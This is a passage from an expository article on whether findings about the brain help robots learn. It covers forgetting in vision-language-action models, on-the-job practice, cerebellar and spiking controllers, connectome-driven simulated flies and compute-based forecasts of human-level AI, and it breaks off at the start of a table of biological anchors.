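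| Method | π0, object tasks | π0, long tasks | GR00T, object tasks | GR00T, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70 | 56 | 75 | 76 |
| EWC | 61 | 54 | 77 | 73 |
| Replay | −1 | −7 | 0 | 8 |

EWC made little difference to forgetting. Replay nearly eliminated it, and π0 even improved slightly on its old tasks. Replay had the advantage of 1,000 stored moments from each task, about a fifth of the data, while EWC stores no recordings. But EWC has to keep a copy of the old weights and an importance value for each one, which can easily take more space than the recordings when a model has billions of weights. EWC's main advantage is privacy, since a family may not want a robot to keep video of their kitchen.

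Pretraining also reduced forgetting. With a store a tenth of that size, the VLAs lost 10 to 20 points, while small networks trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. Some of the lost skills came back after a few steps of retraining, so the model had evidently kept much of the underlying knowledge.

Earlier work outside robotics supports this. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) gave every method the same amount of computing and found that simple replay beat all the more elaborate methods it tested. *Adaptive Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (2024) cites a similar result for methods like EWC. Newer designs follow the brain more closely. *HiMEM* (2026), for example, proposes a hippocampus-inspired memory for VLAs that consolidates and prunes what it stores. To pass the advantage test, such a design would have to beat a plain store of recordings of the same size.

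Zhu and colleagues suspected that simulated tasks understate forgetting, because the tasks resemble one another and may overlap with the model's pretraining data. They collected 4,000 demonstrations of ten real tasks, five using one arm and five using two. The scores below are out of 100, with credit for partly finished tasks.

| Training | One-armed tasks | Two-armed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
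| All five tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One task after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

About one training batch in five was replayed from a small store of earlier demonstrations. In a test on the one-armed tasks, keeping ten demonstrations in total across all the earlier tasks was enough to prevent almost all loss of performance on them.

Surprisingly, replay beat training on all the tasks together for the same number of steps. Zhu and colleagues think the tasks interfere when the model learns them all at once. For the one-armed tasks, however, most of the gap comes from pressing a button, where joint training scored 33.3 and replay scored 100. Without that task, joint training averaged 94.9 and replay averaged 96.5. Each result also comes from a single random seed, so it is safer to conclude that replay did at least as well as joint training.

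Under some conditions a VLA doesn't even need replay. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained VLAs on one simulated task after another by reinforcement learning, with no protection for old skills, and forgetting stayed below two percentage points. They froze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trained only a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ and $A$ are matrices of rank 32, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On one set of tasks, this simple method averaged 81.2% success, compared with 80.2% for replay and 66.1% for EWC.

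The method needed all of its parts. When Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with imitation, the model lost 79 points on earlier tasks, and when they let every weight change, it lost 41. They argue that imitation pushes the model towards the demonstrator's actions, however unlikely it was to choose them, while reinforcement learning raises or lowers the odds of actions the model already tries and so changes the model less. This helps only if the model can already do some of the task, and theirs started at about 57%.

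In these comparisons, EWC, the method with the clearest source in neuroscience, performed worse than plain replay and careful fine-tuning. EWC is only one early method, so the result doesn't rule out better imitations of the brain, but it does mean that forgetting is no longer a good reason to think robots need them.

### Practice and memory on the job

Robots also have to get better at the work they are doing. Physical Intelligence has published three systems for this, which change different parts of the robot.

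The oldest method, Recap, retrains the whole model (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, November 2025). Robots attempt a task, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes steps in to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. An action is labeled "good" if it leaves the robot further ahead than the network predicted. The model then trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an input. When the robot runs, that input is always set to "good".

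Two rounds of 300 attempts raised the number of shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. Box assembly took 960 attempts a round, and output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. In a stricter test, two rounds of 600 attempts taught a robot to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up 97% of the time.

Recap avoids the forgetting problem by starting each round from the original pretrained model and training on everything collected for the task so far. Amin and colleagues chose this approach because they found that it prevented the policy from drifting. No animal could learn this way, but it's a reasonable solution for a company with a data centre. It would get expensive if every robot needed its own version.

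Learning on the robot itself is the aim of Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*. They freeze the VLA and compress its internal activity into a short list of numbers. Two small networks take this list as input. One, the critic, estimates how well an action will turn out, using the temporal-difference rule and a store of past attempts. The other, the actor, edits the movement $\tilde a$ that the VLA proposes. Training makes the actor's movement $a$ as good as it can while keeping it close to the proposal, by minimising

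$$-Q(x,a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the robot's situation, $Q$ is the critic's estimate and $\beta$ sets how closely the actor must follow the VLA. The networks are small enough to update hundreds of times a second.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that a robot learned in two hours, including 15 minutes of practice, to plug in an Ethernet cable faster than its human teachers could by steering it. The robot's median attempt took 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.9 for the teachers and 4.6 for the original model. The robot also found a new technique, pressing and wiggling the plug when the first push failed. On a harder task, driving a tiny screw, success rose from 20% to 65%. A person still had to judge every attempt, and during training decided when small networks should take over from the original model.

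This comes closer than fleet retraining to a robot that improves as it works. It also looks a little like the 1995 theory, with a small part that learns quickly beside a large part that stays stable. But it lacks consolidation, since nothing moves the new skill into the VLA. Physical Intelligence did a similar consolidation by hand when it trained π0.7 on data from earlier specialist models' practice.

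The third system remembers without changing any weights. A robot washing dishes has to keep track of whether it has already added soap, which a policy can't do from the current image alone. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) gives a VLA two kinds of memory. Compressed video covers up to the last 54 seconds, which helps when the robot's arm hides an object or a grasp has just failed. A written summary covers up to 15 minutes. The model rewrites this summary after each step and learns to shorten it, for example by replacing three descriptions of bowls with "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet".

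The robot needed both parts to set out a recipe's ingredients and to clean a kitchen. Leaving things out of the summary also helped, because when the robot kept a full list of its instructions, a few failed grasps filled the list with repeated "pick up bowl" entries, a pattern that was rare in its training. With video memory and examples of corrections, the robot learned to try the other side of a fridge door when the first side wouldn't open.

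Torne and colleagues justify dividing memory into detailed recent memory and condensed older memory by the computation needed to process video, so the division fails the source test, even though it sounds biological. Their system's memory also lasts for only one task, and they leave memories spanning weeks or years to future work. *PhysMem* (2026) also keeps the model frozen, but stores lessons from experience and checks them before relying on them. A robot that learned a household's habits over months would need something like this in addition to practice, and findings about the hippocampus may still be useful for building it.

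### Fifty hours behind the wheel

The other argument for learning from the brain is that people need far less data. Yann LeCun has often said that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have covered many millions of miles. Even if the true figure is nearer 50 hours, the difference seems enormous. Marblestone would credit the brain's reward signals for much of it. However, we should ask how large the gap is before trying to explain it.

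The teenager learning to drive has already been awake for about 90,000 hours, at 14 or 15 hours a day for seventeen years. That time went into watching things move, steering a body or a bicycle through gaps, and guessing what other people will do, and much of it was spent in the passenger seat. Counted the same way, the Ethernet robot seems to learn remarkably quickly.

| | Teenager learning to drive | Robot learning to plug in a cable |
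|---|---|---|
| Practice people quote | Tens of hours | 15 minutes |
| Earlier exposure to the task | Years as a passenger | 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations |
| General experience | About 90,000 waking hours | Tens of thousands of hours of robot data, plus images and text from the web |
| Starting point | A brain and body shaped by evolution | A network and training method chosen by engineers |
| Help | An instructor, road signs and patient drivers | A person who judges each attempt and sometimes takes over |

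The top row of the table is misleading by itself. However, the table doesn't show that robots learn as fast as people, because driving is a much broader skill than inserting a plug.

Evolution is the hardest item to count. It took hundreds of millions of years and a huge number of lives, which suggests a great deal of pretraining. Yet whatever it passes on has to fit into the genome, which holds less information than the weights of a typical VLA. Defenders of today's robots can point to the length of evolution's search, while Zador's side can argue that such a compact set of instructions would be well worth copying if it makes learning this quick.

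People also built the roads to suit human drivers. Signs stand where drivers look, speed limits allow for human reaction times, and the car's controls fit hands and feet. A self-driving car has to use a system designed for human senses and bodies.

Then there is the standard each has to meet. New drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, and a country will license them after a short test. A robot taxi company has to show that its cars are safe, and that takes far more driving than learning does. If a car has no fatal crashes in $n$ miles, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about

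$$r = \frac{3}{n}$$

American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show that it is as safe, an autonomous car would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death, which no teenage driver has ever done.

Prior knowledge accounts for a good part of the remaining gap. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested people on a simple video game and on a disguised version in which ladders no longer looked like ladders and enemies no longer looked dangerous. The time people needed rose from about two minutes to more than twenty. They were still much quicker than the AI programs of the day, so prior knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

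Robots, too, seem to learn less than people do from the same amount of experience. At its reported rate, Figure's Index takes in 90,000 hours of recordings, as many as a teenager has been awake, in less than two days. Helix 2.5 still failed 44% of its trials at chores most teenagers could do. But the recordings lack some of what a teenager experiences, including touch and the results of the teenager's own choices. Teenagers might therefore do better because their data is better, as Sutton would expect, or because they learn in a better way, and we can't tell which by counting hours.

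A fair comparison would require both learners to reach the same level of skill, including in rare and dangerous situations. It would give them the same sensors, controls and feedback, and count earlier experience for both or for neither. In an adapted version of the Ethernet task, beginners would steer the same arms using only the robot's camera views, and researchers would count how many attempts each learner needed to reach the same speed and success rate. Since people have handled plugs for years, the connector should be new to both the beginners and the model.

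## Tests of brain-derived learning in robots and simulated animals

The most direct way to test whether a finding about the brain is useful is to build it into a machine and measure what changes. Engineers have been doing this for fifty years, starting with the cerebellum.

### Cerebellar controllers

Around 1970, David Marr and the American engineer James Albus separately proposed how the cerebellum might learn movements. Each of its output neurons, called Purkinje cells, receives more than 100,000 mixed signals from granule cells, plus one powerful input that Marr and Albus took to be a teaching signal. Albus suggested that this input marks an error and weakens the connections active at the time. In 1982, Masao Ito and colleagues found such weakening in rabbits.

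By then Albus had turned the idea into a robot controller, the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller or CMAC, which he published in 1975. It divides an arm's possible situations into cells, using several overlapping grids that are slightly offset from one another. Any situation $x$ falls into one cell of each grid. The controller adds up the weights stored in those cells to get its command $y$, and splits any correction equally among them:

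$$y(x) = \sum_{i \in A(x)} w_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \frac{y^* - y(x)}{m}$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of active cells, $m$ is the number of grids and $y^*$ is the right command. With eight grids, two neighbouring arm positions might share seven cells. If the command at one position has to rise by 8 units, each of its eight active weights rises by 1, so the command at the neighbouring position rises by 7. CMAC learns quickly because each correction carries over to nearby positions, and it forgets little because distant positions share no cells and keep their old commands.

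CMAC's grids need a lot of memory. A six-jointed arm needs 12 numbers to describe its positions and speeds, and at ten intervals per number each grid has $10^{12}$ cells. Albus compressed the cells into a smaller table, but this approach does not work for camera images. Deep networks have replaced CMAC in most robots. Reinforcement learning researchers, including Sutton, kept the overlapping grids under the name tile coding and used them on small control problems.

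In 1987 Mitsuo Kawato and colleagues in Japan took on a different problem. A feedback controller can act only after an error appears, so a fast arm also needs an inverse model, which computes in advance the command that will produce a desired movement. But nobody can tell the inverse model what the right command would have been. Kawato's group trained it on the output of the feedback controller. The arm receives the sum of both commands, and the inverse model learns from whatever feedback still has to add:

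$$u = u_{\text{ff}} + u_{\text{fb}}, \qquad \Delta w = \eta\,u_{\text{fb}}\,\frac{\partial u_{\text{ff}}}{\partial w}$$

where $u_{\text{ff}}$ comes from the inverse model and $u_{\text{fb}}$ from feedback. Suppose a movement needs a torque of 10, and on each attempt the inverse model takes over a fifth of what feedback was supplying. After ten attempts, feedback supplies only about 1.1. (The numbers are an illustration.)

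Kawato's group ran the method on an industrial arm, and the inverse model gradually took over most of the control. In 1993 Kawato and others reported that Purkinje cells in monkeys fired much as they would if they served as an inverse model for eye movements.

Both controllers came from detailed proposals about a real brain circuit, but their advantage is harder to identify today. In 2004 Jun Nakanishi and Stefan Schaal showed that Kawato's method is a form of adaptive control, which engineers had developed without drawing on research about the cerebellum. Most walking humanoids now get their robustness from training in varied simulations. Engineers still combine a predicted command with a feedback correction, which is standard in robot arms.

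*SaiVLA-0* (2026) also borrows names from the brain. It describes a VLA with a frozen "Cerebrum", an adapter called the "Pons" and a fast action decoder called the "Cerebellum". This division is practical because an engineer who changes the robot has to retrain only the decoder. But the decoder chooses among categories of action in parallel, a method that takes little from the cerebellar circuit Marr and Albus described.

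### Learning words by predicting

Researchers have also applied predictive coding to robots. In 2025 Prasanna Vijayaraghavan, Jun Tani and colleagues at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) published a model in *Science Robotics* that learns language together with action. According to OIST's *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand*, the network receives video of a robot arm moving coloured blocks, the arm's joint angles, and an instruction such as "put red on blue". It has to predict the video and joint angles from the instruction alone, and produce the instruction from the video and joint angles.

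Networks of this type learn by minimising a quantity called free energy, which in simplified form is

$$F = \sum_t \left[\frac{\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + w\,D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\Vert\, p_t)\right]$$

The squared term measures how far the prediction $\hat{x}_t$ was from the real input $x_t$, with $\sigma$ as the expected amount of noise. The other term measures how much the network revised its internal state, from $p_t$ before the input to $q_t$ after it, and $w$ sets the penalty for such revisions.

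The researchers studied compositionality, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. A toddler who knows "red" from a ball and a truck can apply it to a tomato. The most varied training group had 40 combinations of five colours and eight verb phrases, such as "grasp yellow" and "move red to left", and the other groups had fewer. The researchers then tested the networks on new block positions and new combinations of words. Average errors stayed within 0.07 on the study's scale. They rose as the training became less varied, especially for new combinations of words. These scores measure prediction errors, so they don't show how often a real arm would put the right block in the right place.

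The experiment draws on predictive coding, a theory about the brain that remains unproven. Training used backpropagation, so the experiment didn't test a learning rule that brains are known to use. The published comparison varied the training data but not the brain-inspired part, so an ordinary network might have gained just as much from varied data, as π0.7 did without predictive coding.

Vijayaraghavan says that the model needs far less data and computing than a large language model, and that it makes more mistakes, but ones similar to those people make. OIST concedes that the two can't be meaningfully compared on effectiveness, because they serve different purposes. To test fairly whether the model has an advantage, researchers would train a standard robot policy on the same block videos. For now, the model's main use is in research on child development, since it is small enough for scientists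 to follow what happens inside it.

### A robot with a reflex

NeuroVLA combines several brain-inspired parts in a working robot. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroVLA*, divide the controller of a two-armed humanoid into modules named after the cortex, the cerebellum and the spinal cord. The cortical module is a standard vision-language model that condenses the scene and the instruction into a short code $z$. The cerebellar module summarises recent joint positions, speeds and forces as $h$, and uses them to adjust the code:

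$$z_{\text{mod}} = (1 + \gamma(h)) \odot (z \odot g(h)) + b(h)$$

The gate $g$ limits how much of the plan gets through, $\gamma$ rescales it and $b$ shifts it. If the arm hits something, $\gamma$ can fall to about −1, which cancels the forward movement, while $b$ adds a backward movement.

The spinal module turns the adjusted code into motor commands using spiking neurons. An ordinary artificial neuron outputs a number at every step. A spiking neuron stays silent until its stored voltage $u$ crosses a threshold $\vartheta$:

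$$u[t] = \lambda\,u[t-1] + \sum_j w_j\,s_j[t] - \vartheta\,s[t-1]$$

Here $s$ is 1 when a neuron fires and 0 when it doesn't. Because $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, old input fades gradually, which gives the neuron a short memory.

In a collision test, NeuroVLA recovered in 54.8% of trials, while four other VLAs (OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and WorldVLA) never recovered and often kept pushing along the blocked path. NeuroVLA's arm began to withdraw in under 50 milliseconds, without waiting for the cortical module, which takes more than 200 milliseconds. NeuroVLA also outperformed the same four models at laboratory tasks such as pouring liquid and shaking a flask.

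However, a collision test favours a robot that checks its force sensors 200 times a second over models built mainly around vision. Industrial robots have long stopped or backed away when they sense unexpected force. An experimenter could credit the cerebellar design for the result only if the other models had the same force readings and a fast way to respond to them.

The ablations show that the modules matter. Average jerk (how abruptly the commanded acceleration changes) was 75.6% lower with the cerebellar module active. On simulated tasks, a version whose spiking neurons ran for several steps succeeded more often than one that ran for a single step. But the ablations are incomplete because Guo and colleagues didn't replace the modules with ordinary ones of the same size, and a simple smoothing filter would also reduce jerk.

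The cerebellar module is made of standard AI components. Its memory is a gated recurrent unit, which AI researchers introduced in 2014 for machine translation, and the formula that adjusts the code comes from work on answering questions about pictures. Guo and colleagues describe the correspondence between their modules and the brain as a design hypothesis and don't claim that the anatomy matches. The robot learned by imitation, using an approximate form of backpropagation, and doesn't keep learning while it operates. At most, this work transfers the layout of the brain's motor system, not the way that system learns.

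### Saving energy is not learning better

The spinal module ran on a programmable chip that used 0.87 millijoules per computation, or about 0.4 watts. This leaves out the graphics processor that ran the other modules, as well as the sensors and motors. Suppose the processor draws 60 watts, the motors draw 200 and an ordinary controller would have drawn 5. Replacing that controller saves 4.6 watts out of 265, less than 2%. (These figures are illustrative.)

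How much energy a spiking chip saves depends on how often its neurons fire. An ordinary network does a multiplication and an addition for every connection. A spiking network needs only an addition, and only when a spike arrives, but it usually has to run for several steps. If neurons fire on a fraction $r$ of $T$ steps, then

$$\frac{E_{\text{spiking}}}{E_{\text{ordinary}}} = r\,T\,\frac{E_{\text{add}}}{E_{\text{multiply and add}}}$$

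A common estimate for older chips is 0.9 picojoules for an addition and 4.6 picojoules for a multiplication plus an addition. At those values, a spiking network that runs for four steps, with its neurons firing 20% of the time, would use about a sixth of the energy of an ordinary network. If it ran for 16 steps and its neurons fired half the time, it would use more energy than the ordinary network. These calculations leave out the energy used to move data.

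In 2024 Federico Paredes-Vallés, Jesse Hagenaars and colleagues in the Netherlands flew a small drone using a spiking neural network on Intel's Loihi chip. Running the network took 7 to 12 milliwatts, on top of the 940 milliwatts the chip drew while idle. But the researchers trained the network before the flights, partly by simulated evolution, so the drone isn't evidence that spiking neurons learn better.

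In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested spiking more directly by taking an ordinary network and changing only its neurons to spiking ones. The original network could learn to make a simulated fly walk, but the spiking version never produced a stable gait. Poor tuning may explain this one failure, and other spiking controllers clearly work, but spiking didn't make learning easier here.

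The savings would matter more if they covered the whole robot. *Spike-driven Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) uses spiking networks at every stage from camera image to movement, while keeping the attention and action chunks of ordinary VLAs.

### Robots run by living neurons

Some researchers have used brain tissue itself. In 2008 Kevin Warwick and colleagues in Britain connected a dish of rat neurons to a small wheeled robot, so that the robot's sonar stimulated the cells and their activity steered its wheels. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues reported that human and mouse neurons in a dish got better at the video game Pong when they received unpredictable stimulation after every miss.

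Experiments like these may reveal how neurons learn, but they don't count as transfer, because the engineers haven't built a finding from the tissue into a machine. They use the tissue itself, which they can do without knowing how it works.

The table applies the three tests to the main robot cases.

| Case | Source | Specificity | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMAC (1975) | Good: a detailed theory of the cerebellum's circuit | Good: the overlapping grids produce the fast, local learning | Useful on small problems, but unable to handle camera images |
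| Kawato's inverse model (1987) | Good: a theory of the cerebellum that later recordings supported | Good: the inverse model learns from the feedback command | Unclear, since it is a form of adaptive control |
| Okinawa robot (2025) | Moderate: an unproven theory of the brain | Not shown: the comparison varied the data | Not shown |
| NeuroVLA (2026) | Weak: a loose resemblance to the motor system | Partial: the modules help, but ordinary ones might help as much | Beat four VLAs built mainly around vision |
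| Spiking drone (2024) | Good for hardware: neurons communicate in spikes | Good for energy, not shown for learning | Very low power, but no shown gain in learning |
| Living neurons | None: engineers use the tissue without copying a finding | Does not apply | None shown |

### Simulated animals trained in the ordinary way

Some experiments are much easier to do on a simulated animal than on a living one. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) point out in *The embodied brain* that researchers can read or change anything in a simulation, whereas most methods for altering activity in a living brain affect either a few neurons or far too many. They also warn that the artificial networks often lack realistic wiring and the simulated bodies often lack detailed muscles and sense organs.

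The best-known example is a virtual rat. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, used reinforcement learning to train a network to move a simulated rat's body the way real rats had moved. No wiring map constrained the network. The team had also recorded neurons in the real rats, so it could check whether the network's activity predicted theirs. In their simplest form, such checks fit a weighted sum

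$$\hat{r}_i(t) = \sum_j b_{ij}\,h_j(t)$$

to part of the recording and test it on the rest, where $\hat{r}_i$ is the predicted firing of neuron $i$ and $h_j$ is the activity of the network's unit $j$.

The network predicted activity in the rats' motor cortex and part of the striatum better than any feature of their movements did. This fits the idea that both regions work out the commands a desired movement requires, as Kawato had proposed for the cerebellum. In August 2025, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that a software bug had hidden some of the recorded spikes. Fixing it raised the number of striatal neurons from 1,249 to 2,654 and added 334 in the motor cortex, but didn't change the conclusions.

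In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) used microscope scans of a dissected fly to build a detailed simulated body with 67 parts and 102 possible joint movements. They trained one ordinary network to fly, using only about 43 seconds of flight recordings, and another to walk, using about 64 minutes of recordings. Both networks also needed a lot of practice, about 100 million simulation steps for flying and a billion for walking.

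The researchers then compared the model with recordings kept out of training. The model followed the same paths, moved its legs in a similar order and made similar small changes to its wingbeat in sharp turns. They compared behaviour, not neural activity, and they don't present the networks as exact models of the fly's nervous system. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes the controllers of this model and another, NeuroMechFly, as relatively simple.

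In these projects, ordinary AI methods helped scientists study animals. Even the distributional reinforcement learning used to train the fly came from AI research.

### What a fly's wiring adds

A connectome lets researchers fix a controller's connections in advance. They still have to supply what the connectome leaves out, such as how easily each neuron fires, and connect the network to a body.

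In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to The Transmitter. The company's more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that a simulation built from the fly's connectome received signals representing tastes and dust. A few of its output neurons then set the virtual fly's speed, turning, grooming and feeding. Controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies moved the legs. The team chose the links between brain and body by hand, and described the visual activity as somewhat "decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did.

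Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with a "digital sphinx", a simulated worm brain in a fly's body. The worm has about 300 neurons and no legs. Once the researchers had trained the connection between brain and body, the fly walked. If a trained interface can produce good walking, then good walking is not evidence that the brain's wiring is responsible.

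Jin and colleagues dealt with this by comparing different wirings under the same training. Their controller, FlyGM, updates the state $h_v$ of each neuron by

$$h_v \leftarrow f\!\left(\sum_u W_{vu}\,h_u,\; \eta_v\right)$$

The connectome fixes $W$, the strength and sign of every connection. Training sets the shared function $f$, a description $\eta_v$ of each neuron, and the networks that link the brain to the body. The table shows the average error in the fly's direction, in degrees, at 3 centimetres a second.

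| Controller | Straight ahead | Gentler turn | Sharper turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring with measured strengths | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Fly wiring with equal strengths | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Shuffled wiring, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random wiring | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary network | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The shuffled network had equal connection strengths, so the fairest comparison is with the second row. In that comparison, the fly's wiring reduces the error on the sharper turn by 19%, rather than the 39% calculated from the full model. When Jin and colleagues also removed the individual descriptions of neurons, the error rose to 13.2, about the same as for the shuffled network. FlyGM still does well on specificity because, in its usual form, the real wiring outperformed shuffled wiring on every test.

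The evidence for an advantage over ordinary networks is weaker. Every controller learned from demonstrations produced by an ordinary network with the same four layers of 512 units. The ordinary network in the table also had to compress 1,253 inputs into 32 numbers, as FlyGM does, so it may not have been the best network for comparison. FlyGM ran more slowly and used more memory.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a spiking network of 172,433 neurons and did not train it. They kept the settings published in an earlier study and connected the network to a fly's body with two hand-written rules. The fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses, compared with 18% with shuffled wiring and 7% by random wandering.

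This is strong evidence that the wiring matters, but only for a narrow job. One of the hand-written rules sets the turning direction by comparing the smell on the left and right. The brain contributes mainly one number, which sets how attractive the odour is. When the researchers fixed that number at a positive value in a simpler course with three sources, flies with shuffled wiring reached 2.55 sources on average, and flies without the brain's main centre for learning odours reached all three. An engineer who wanted a robot to follow a smell could use the turning rule with a constant and leave out the connectome.

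The same study tested a learning rule found in real flies. A dopamine signal weakened recently active connections from odour-coding cells to neurons that promote approach. All 20 simulated flies reached the odour before training, but none did afterwards, and they turned away from it.

But the flies also learned to turn away when the signal came without the odour, because about two thirds of the odour-coding cells were firing anyway. Minnick and colleagues then reduced one type of connection to 15% of its mapped strength, which quietened those cells. After that, only the flies that received the odour and the signal together learned to avoid the odour. This is one of the few cases in which a learning rule with good biological support has worked in a simulated body, but it required a correction to the wiring map, and the researchers didn't compare the rule with a standard learning method.

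Using a connectome with a different body adds problems. *The cyborg fly* (2026) found that reflexes still worked with engineered actuators, but coordination needed substitutes. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller with 3,609 units, labelled after fly neurons, on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. It completed 61 of 63 walking tests, compared with 62 for a reference controller that could also sense ground height.

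The tests measured survival and forward progress, so one run passed even though the robot drifted more than three metres sideways. When Guan and colleagues erased the network's memory before every step, the robot failed within 1.3 seconds, but any controller that depends on memory might also fail under those conditions. They had no record of how the original wiring was turned into this network, and they did not train a matching network with different wiring. They acknowledge that their results don't show an advantage for the fly's design.

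### Brain-like activity from ordinary training

None of these tests settles whether brain findings help. Looking inside a controller to check whether it works like a brain can mislead, and a robot arm from Peking University shows why. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, built a flexible arm with artificial muscles that contract when a current heats them. They trained a 512-unit network with a memory to control it, using ordinary reinforcement learning in varied simulations. The real arm's average error was under 5 millimetres, even after some of its muscles had failed.

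In a monkey's motor cortex, activity settles into a preparatory state before a reach and then rotates during the movement. If $x$ lists the activity of all the neurons, the rotating part follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Mx, \qquad M^{\top} = -M$$

The condition on $M$ means that $x$ changes direction without growing or shrinking. The robot's network developed both phases, although nobody had built them in or trained it on recordings from monkeys. A network without memory had much weaker rotations and controlled the arm worse. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) had already described rotations in a network that controlled a simulated rat.

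One explanation is that brains and artificial networks may arrive at similar solutions because they face similar problems when they control a body. Chen and colleagues found that the rotations pushed the arm sideways to the direction of the reach, which they think helps correct the arm's course. If so, any good learner with a memory might develop such rotations.

Some resemblances between artificial networks and brains may come partly from researchers' methods. A few neuroscientists have argued that the usual analysis finds rotations in almost any orderly sequence of activity. Chen and colleagues partly answered this by showing that artificial data with similar statistics rotated much less. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks often develop units like the brain's grid cells, which help animals navigate, only when researchers make particular design choices, so this resemblance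 is partly a result of those choices.

Either way, brain-like activity is weak evidence that someone used a finding about the brain. Its strength depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{resemblance} \mid \text{transfer})}{P(\text{resemblance} \mid \text{ordinary training})}$$

If, hypothetically, 80% of controllers based on brain findings and 60% of ordinary ones had such activity, seeing it would multiply the odds of transfer by only about 1.3. Convergence could even suggest that transfer is unnecessary, because engineers don't have to copy a solution that ordinary training already produces.

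### The NeuroAI Turing test

In 2025 Jenelle Feather, Meenakshi Khosla, Apurva Ratan Murty and Aran Nayebi proposed a stricter way to judge resemblance, which they called the NeuroAI Turing test. The embodied Turing test looks only at behaviour. Theirs also requires a model's internal activity to be as close to an animal's as one animal's is to another's:

$$D(\text{model}, \text{animal}) \le D(\text{animal}, \text{another animal})$$

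where $D$ is some measure of the difference between two sets of activity. Suppose recordings from one rat predict 60% of the variation in another rat's neurons. A model that predicts 45% fails, while one that predicts 60% passes, since even a real rat does no better. This is a more sensible target than 100%. It is also harder to meet than the comparison in the virtual rat study, where the network had to beat descriptions of the rats' movements.

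The test would be useful to neuroscientists who want a stand-in for an animal's brain. But because of convergence, a network trained in the ordinary way could pass it, just as it could pass the embodied test. Kawato's robot arm would almost certainly fail, although its design came from a theory of the cerebellum. Passing also wouldn't show whether a robot can do useful work.

It wouldn't show that the model learns like an animal either, because two networks can end up with similar activity after learning by different rules. To test this, researchers would have to compare how activity changes across practice sessions in animals and models learning the same new skill.

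## Forecasts of when robots will match human skill

Anyone who predicts when robots will match people has to guess whether the methods robots already use will be enough, but few forecasters state that guess. The best-known forecast based on the brain assumes that ordinary training will work, and uses the brain only to estimate how much computing the training needs.

### The brain as a yardstick

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how much computing would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computing in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers.

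The method he trusted most counts signals between neurons. A brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, and he thought each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. He allowed between 1 and 100 operations for the effect of each signal on the next neuron. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives

$$10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13} \quad\text{to}\quad 10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17} \ \text{FLOP per second}$$

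He thought this range would probably cover learning too, though he was much less sure of that part.

Another method estimates the computing needed to do the job of the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and scales that up to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that the retina's job takes $10^9$ calculations a second, which implies $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ for the brain. Newer networks that predict how retinal cells fire imply $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$. Carlsmith treated these higher figures as weak evidence because the networks may use more computing than the task requires.

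Joseph Carlsmith concluded in 2020 that $10^{15}$ floating-point operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than $10^{21}$ at under 10%. Ten of the $10,000 graphics chips he used for comparison could together reach $10^{15}$.

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used his estimate in a 2020 draft report on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, she estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford it. She weighted six estimates of the computing required, called biological anchors.

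| Anchor | Training needs about as much computing as | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
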